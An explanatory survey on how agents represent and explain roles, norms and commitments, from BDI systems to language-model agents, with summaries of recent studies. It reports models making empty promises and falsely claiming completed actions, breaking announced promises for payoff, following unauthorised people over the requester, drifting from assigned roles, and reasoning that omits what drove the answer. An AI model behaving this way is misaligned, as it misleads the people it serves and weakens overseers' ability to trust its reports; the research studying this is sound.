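Only the theft and exploration rules begin with a walk to a cabinet, so he may want the item and believe that the owner is distracted, or he may want to explore. The observer ranks theft first because the role makes getting the item one of his goals but only gives him a rule for exploring. It therefore predicts that he will open the cabinet, steal the item and close the cabinet.

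The thief's role narrows the possible explanations by excluding the rules of other characters, such as the shop owner, and by ranking the remaining goals. Norms can change which explanation is better. Stealing is forbidden in the shop, so if the observer assumes that the thief obeys norms, perhaps because a guard is present, exploration becomes the better explanation. In their formal model, Sindlar and colleagues use norms only to rank predictions, and they leave the use of norms in explanation to future work.

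The method makes the strong assumptions that the observer sees every action and knows each agent's role, and that the role's rules account for everything the agent does. The last assumption is reasonable in a game whose designer controls the characters, but not in an open system. If the shopping agent had put its own rule first and bought the camera for 95 euros, an observer who considered only the club's rules could not have explained the purchase. Sindlar and colleagues illustrate their method with the thief but don't measure how often it identifies the right goal.

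### Explaining why an agent kept or broke a norm

Representing an agent's obligations explicitly can help explain its failures. If an agent logs what it believes it owes separately from its goals, the log can show whether the agent missed a payment because it never learned of the debt or because it decided to keep the money.

The agents in Winikoff and colleagues' work that decide whether to buy a train ticket could also explain their decisions. An agent that dislikes paying for public goods could report that it travelled without a ticket because it minded the price more than the expected fine. Winikoff and colleagues leave such explanations to future work, and give the example of an agent that walks to avoid a fine.

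These explanations would mention a norm, but the agent's reason would be to avoid the fine. If an agent bought a ticket for that reason but told an inspector that it did so because passengers ought to pay, it would be claiming a better motive than it had. The club's buyer, by contrast, applied its role's rule without calculating a penalty, so it can truthfully cite the rule as its reason.

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) examines what agents should tell others after breaking a norm such as wearing a mask at the office. In its simulations, observers may punish a violation or accept the reason given for it. Some agents share all the relevant information, while others share only what fits their own values and the observer's. The paper reports that agents that consider values are better at resolving conflicts. All of the agents are simulated, so this is not evidence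 about how people would react. An agent that selects reasons to suit its listener may also leave out the reason that mattered most.

### Accurate answers and satisfying ones

An explanation is accurate if the things it cites helped to produce the decision. The surveys instead measured whether people liked an explanation. For example, Winikoff and Sidorenko asked participants whether they could imagine a human giving the explanation. A false explanation could do well on this question, and participants had no log to check it against.

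Even an accurate explanation depends on how the programmer organised the agent. Harbers and colleagues point out that two agents can behave identically but explain themselves differently, because one programmer put an action under a main goal and the other under a subgoal. They also suggest adding background beliefs that the agent always holds, purely to improve its explanations. The program checks these beliefs, so an explanation can truthfully cite them, but the agent would have acted the same way if the programmer had left them out.

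A trace also covers only what the agent stores. The shopping agent can report that the club limits buyers to 90 euros, but not why the club chose that figure. The treasurer may have wanted to protect the club's savings, or may simply have copied an old rule. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer adopt Malle's distinction between an agent's reasons for an action, which are its beliefs and goals, and the causal history of those reasons, which is where the beliefs and goals came from. The club could store its purpose beside the rule, but the agent would only be repeating a note that it couldn't verify and that played no part in its decision. If the agent stores the rule as an obligation to the club, it can at least tell its owner that the club is the one to ask.

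The user studies give reasonable support to explanations that combine beliefs with goals or preferences, but none of them tested obligations or roles. The argument for including these is that people could then learn who can change a decision and when the agent would decide differently. A direct test could give two groups different explanations of why the agent refused the camera. One group would read that the price was above 90 euros, and the other that the agent couldn't pay more than 90 euros *as the club's buyer*. Both would then predict whether the agent would accept the same offer when shopping for its owner. The agent would accept, but only the second group would have the information to work this out.

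## Do agents built on language models have such states?

An AGENT-0 program keeps a list of its obligations in memory, where a person can read it. Many agents now run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. These agents usually have no such list.

### A role written in the instructions

Suppose a conference builds a reviewing agent on a language model. The conference describes the role in ordinary sentences: the agent is a reviewer, should judge papers by certain criteria, must submit each review by Friday and may not reveal what it has read. Software around the model then runs it in a loop.

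1. The software sends the model these instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as one that opens a paper and one that submits a review. All this text is the model's "context".
2. The model produces a message or a request to use a tool.
3. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.

If the conversation gets too long, the software may replace part of it with a summary. Some agents can also save notes and read them later.

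*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its prompt, the record of its conversation and its ability to use tools. None of these is reserved for obligations, so if the agent promises the chair a review by Friday, the promise is one sentence among thousands in the conversation record.

An internal state that causes this agent's behaviour could be in three places: the text in the context, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes that text) and any records that the surrounding software keeps. The text can qualify, because if the software deleted the Friday deadline from it, the agent could no longer act on that deadline. But a sentence in the context can also have no effect on what the model does next.

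Leaving a role also works differently. If the chair writes "you are no longer a reviewer", the old instructions stay in the context, and the language model has to infer that they no longer apply. The software could instead delete those instructions, which would be closer to leaving a role in the four-operation model.

### Do agents keep to their roles?

Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular systems in which several language model agents work together, often in roles borrowed from a company. Human experts read records of the agents' work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 records, from models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

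One of the 14 kinds of failure is disobeying the role specification, for example when one agent takes decisions that belong to another's role. It accounts for only 1.5 per cent in one version of the paper. The 14 shares add up to 100 per cent, so this seems to be a share of failures and doesn't show how many runs had this one. The percentages have also changed between revisions, as *Maat* (2026) points out, so the exact figure deserves little weight. *Maat* proposes separate software that checks agents' work against declared role boundaries.

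These agents had little reason to leave their roles, because one designer wrote them all to work on a shared task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that serve different people and have private information. Some of its categories, such as collusion against the rules of the system, have no counterpart in the earlier list. A low rate of disobedience inside one company's software is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave in an open marketplace.

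An agent may also keep to its role at first and gradually lose it, which researchers call "persona drift". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suggested that this happens because the instructions make up less and less of what the model attends to as the conversation grows.

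That model is now several generations old, but newer ones drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted which models would drift most. Replacing the conversation with a summary did not reliably undo the drift.

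Most of this drift was in the models' tone and how they described themselves. A coding agent that starts to sound less like an assistant may still write the code it was asked for, so such drift is weak evidence that an agent has abandoned its duties. Experiments on promises test more directly whether agents fulfill their duties.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

AGENT-0 checks that an agent can perform an action before storing a commitment to it, but a language model can promise anything it can put into words. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises to remind its user of something tomorrow, although it won't run again until the user writes.

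Tang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) 293 requests of this kind. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their responses failed, mostly because they contained a promise the model couldn't keep or a false claim to have done something. The failure rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, was 4.4 per cent.

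Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote cut their failures nearly in half. When the models had a scheduling tool, telling them this made no difference, because the remaining problem was promising a reminder without setting one. Every model sometimes did this, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

The rates don't measure how common empty promises are in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues searched two public chat logs for suitable requests but kept none, and they used templates to write just over half of their requests. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own.

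### Promises that an agent could profit from breaking

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested promises that models could keep but might prefer to break, using six games with three to five players. In one, each player has 5 tokens and announces how many it will put into a common pool. The players then choose in private how many to put in, and the game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among them.

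If three players each announce 5 tokens and all keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one secretly keeps its tokens, it ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

Across all the games, nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68.2 per cent), followed by GPT-5-mini (66.7) and GPT-5 (63.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the average, and Qwen3-30B did so least often (29.4 per cent).

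Some of these departures harmed nobody. In another game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go, so a player that announced it would stay at home may notice that there is room and go after all. Models departed from their announcements 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so could help them without hurting the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it would help them at the group's expense.

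These announcements were probably not promises in Singh's sense, because a commitment must trace back to something the debtor communicated. The experimenters chose each announcement and told the model that the announcement was its own. They also told the model to maximise its payout and did not tell it that announcements were binding, so a model that broke its word was following its instructions. Shi and colleagues reply that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own as well, but they didn't test this.

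In *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal, models make their own promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that models broke promises to support another player or join an attack 60 to 78 per cent of the time, but more often kept promises to defend or stay neutral. Human players break promises too, so these results do not show what a model would do as a reviewer, where its role requires it to keep them.

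### Who may cancel a promise?

A third experiment gives the model no reason to cheat. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, start from Singh's rule that the creditor, or the group whose policies apply, can release a debtor. They placed an assistant in a simulated company chat and ran episodes like this one:

1. Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room called Maple once the agenda is final.
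2. The assistant promises to do so. The researchers wrote this reply in advance, so it was the same for every model.
3. Other people chat and ask the assistant unrelated questions.
4. Someone cancels the booking. It may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot.
5. After more chat, a message announces that the agenda is final.

If Alice cancelled, the assistant should not book the room. If a colleague without authority cancelled, the assistant should keep its promise or check with Alice.

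The smaller models often failed in the first case. Qwen3.5-9B booked the room in 69 per cent of runs after Alice had cancelled. It typically acknowledged her message, said it wouldn't book Maple, and then booked it a few turns later when the agenda was ready, even though her cancellation and its own reply were still in the context.

Larger models made the opposite mistake. When a colleague with no authority told them directly not to book the room, Qwen3.8-27B abandoned its promise to book it in 89 per cent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent, mostly without asking anyone. They had followed the conversation, but they treated the last person to give a clear order as having the authority to give it.

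Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions stating that only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it, and that the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. With this addition, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never dropped a promise on the word of someone without authority. The smaller models still carried out promises that Alice had cancelled.

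An agent has to know who can release it from a commitment and keep track of whether anyone has. These are separate abilities, and the theories of commitment treat them separately. In Telang and colleagues' life cycle, what the agent tracks is the commitment's state. Wei and colleagues found that recording only part of this information can do harm. When they showed the models a note that the promise was open and owed to Alice, but didn't update it after she cancelled, Gemma-4-12B carried out cancelled promises in 74 per cent of runs, up from 53 per cent.

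### Character in the network's activations

A role might also exist as a pattern in a model's activations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to whole characters in the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

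1. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each character.
2. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave a "role vector" for each character.
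4. They subtracted the average role vector from the model's average activations when it answered as itself.

The result is a direction called the assistant axis. The reviewer and consultant roles are close to the model's ordinary character on this axis, and the bard and ghost roles are far from it.

Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction affects behaviour by pushing the activations along it while the models answered. They told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name. It normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. So the activations contain an internal state in the stronger sense, one that changes what the model does.

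They also developed a way to hold a model near its usual character, called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation at some layer, v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along that axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed for ⟨h, v⟩. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, h stays the same. In tests with prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

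On the same measure, models in conversations of up to 15 turns stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, but not how much it had moved since its previous answer. This suggests that drift depends more on the user's current request than on the length of the conversation. However, *ContextEcho* used far longer sessions and measured behaviour instead of activations, so both findings can be right.

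These experiments did not find an obligation. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. A role vector averages over hundreds of answers to general questions, so it can hardly contain the fact that a particular review is due to a particular chair on Friday. The network may represent such facts in some other way, but the experiments didn't look for them.

### Can a model report why it acted?

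A BDI agent can cite its stored beliefs and goals. A language model can write out its reasoning, but that text is more output from the same network, and it may omit what determined the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

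To see whether models acknowledged breaking their announcements, Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about it, such as noting that nobody would see). For most models, most cases scored at the low end.

Shi and colleagues conclude that models usually break promises because they pursue the payoff unreflectively, not because they deliberately deceive. But the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", so a model that didn't mention its promise may have ignored it, or may have weighed it without writing this down. Shi and colleagues accept that their method can't detect unwritten reasoning, and suggest combining it with measurements of the network's activations.

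A person who relies on a model's own account therefore faces another form of the problem seen in Wei's small models. The agent's statement "I won't book Maple" was clear but wrong.

### Bringing back explicit commitments

Some researchers who worked on earlier agents think that builders of newer ones should reuse the field's existing work. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue for explicit models such as BDI architectures, norms and institutions. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, asks whether the new field is reinventing what already exists. Botti notes that the attitudes in BDI systems are explicit data structures. Other software can therefore inspect and update them, which it can't easily do with a promise recorded only in a transcript.

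One way to follow this advice is to keep the BDI loop and put language models inside it. NatBDI, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, stores beliefs and plans in ordinary language. A reviewing agent built this way might work as follows:

1. The chair writes that a paper is assigned to the agent and the review is due on Friday. The agent stores this sentence as a belief.
2. The message triggers two plans. The first applies if "the agent has an unfinished review" and leads to reading the paper and writing the review. The second applies if "the agent has a conflict of interest" and leads to telling the chair.
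3. A language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from others compares each condition with the agent's beliefs.
4. It finds that the first condition follows and the second doesn't, so the agent adopts the first plan as an intention.
5. The agent carries out the plan's steps.

A programmer can see which plan the agent chose and which condition it relied on. The third step is the weak point. If the agent believes that its owner's doctoral supervisor wrote the paper, it should infer that the second condition holds, but the model might fail to make that inference.

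*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a different division of work, in a simulated conversation partner for trainee child helpline workers. Prewritten rules govern the simulated character's beliefs and the structure of the conversation, while a language model helps make the exchange natural. The paper recommends pairing a language model with a BDI system rather than replacing the BDI system, partly because of the model's biases. The designer still has to write all the rules.

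Such systems are mostly at an early stage. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists the hybrid of BDI and language models as a research prototype. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which lets programs in an existing agent language call language models, reports little earlier work of this kind. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) describes a system whose agents have beliefs, desires and intentions, but not yet obligations or commitments.

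Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an explicit store of commitments helps. They gave five models a ledger for recording each promise, to whom it was owed, and whether it was open, released, done or on hold. The software showed each model its ledger after every message. The models wrote every entry except the one about the original promise. The table shows the percentage of episodes each model handled fully correctly.

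| Model | Neither | Ledger only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 33 | 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 39 | 63 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 35 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 43 | 49 | 83 |

With the ledger alone, four of the models almost never carried out cancelled promises. Their overall scores barely improved, however, because without the policy they also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on those entries. With both the ledger and the policy, every model did better than with the policy alone, though the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-6 Luna.

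Llama-3.1-8B recorded 97 per cent of valid cancellations in its ledger but still carried out 24 per cent of the promises that people had cancelled. Like the "rebellious" agent, which has a full commitment store but no rule to act on it, the model often did not follow its own correct entries.

### Can capable models do without them?

With the one-paragraph policy in its instructions but no ledger, GPT-6.1 Sol never carried out a cancelled promise, and it dropped a promise on the word of someone without authority in only 1 per cent of cases. It handled 81 per cent of episodes fully correctly, nearly as many as GPT-6 Luna did with both the ledger and the policy. Some of its errors came from a task whose request omitted the text it was supposed to post, so it asked for the text instead of posting.

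Letting smaller models reason before they answered also helped them keep track of promises. With reasoning, Gemma-4-12B carried out 9 per cent of cancelled promises instead of 53 per cent. Without the policy, however, reasoning also made it more likely to drop promises when the wrong person told it to. If models keep improving in this way, a designer might reasonably prefer a paragraph of English to a set of data structures and rules, which take longer to write and cover only the cases their author thought of.

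This is an argument against a separate store more than against explicit norms. The policy that raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score was itself a norm, and without it the model scored 50 per cent. Ability alone did not give the model the right rule about who can release a promise, and an organisation would have to state that rule with or without a separate store.

The episodes were also short, scripted and harmless, and a model that keeps to its role in a simulated chat may not do so when it has more freedom.

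A record outside the model has another use, however capable the model is. If GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly drops Alice's booking, the chat contains the evidence, but somebody has to read it and work out what the assistant owed. If the company's software maintained a ledger, a simple check could find an open promise whose condition has come true and alert Alice before Friday. The ledger in Wei and colleagues' experiment would not be enough, because the model decided what to write in it.
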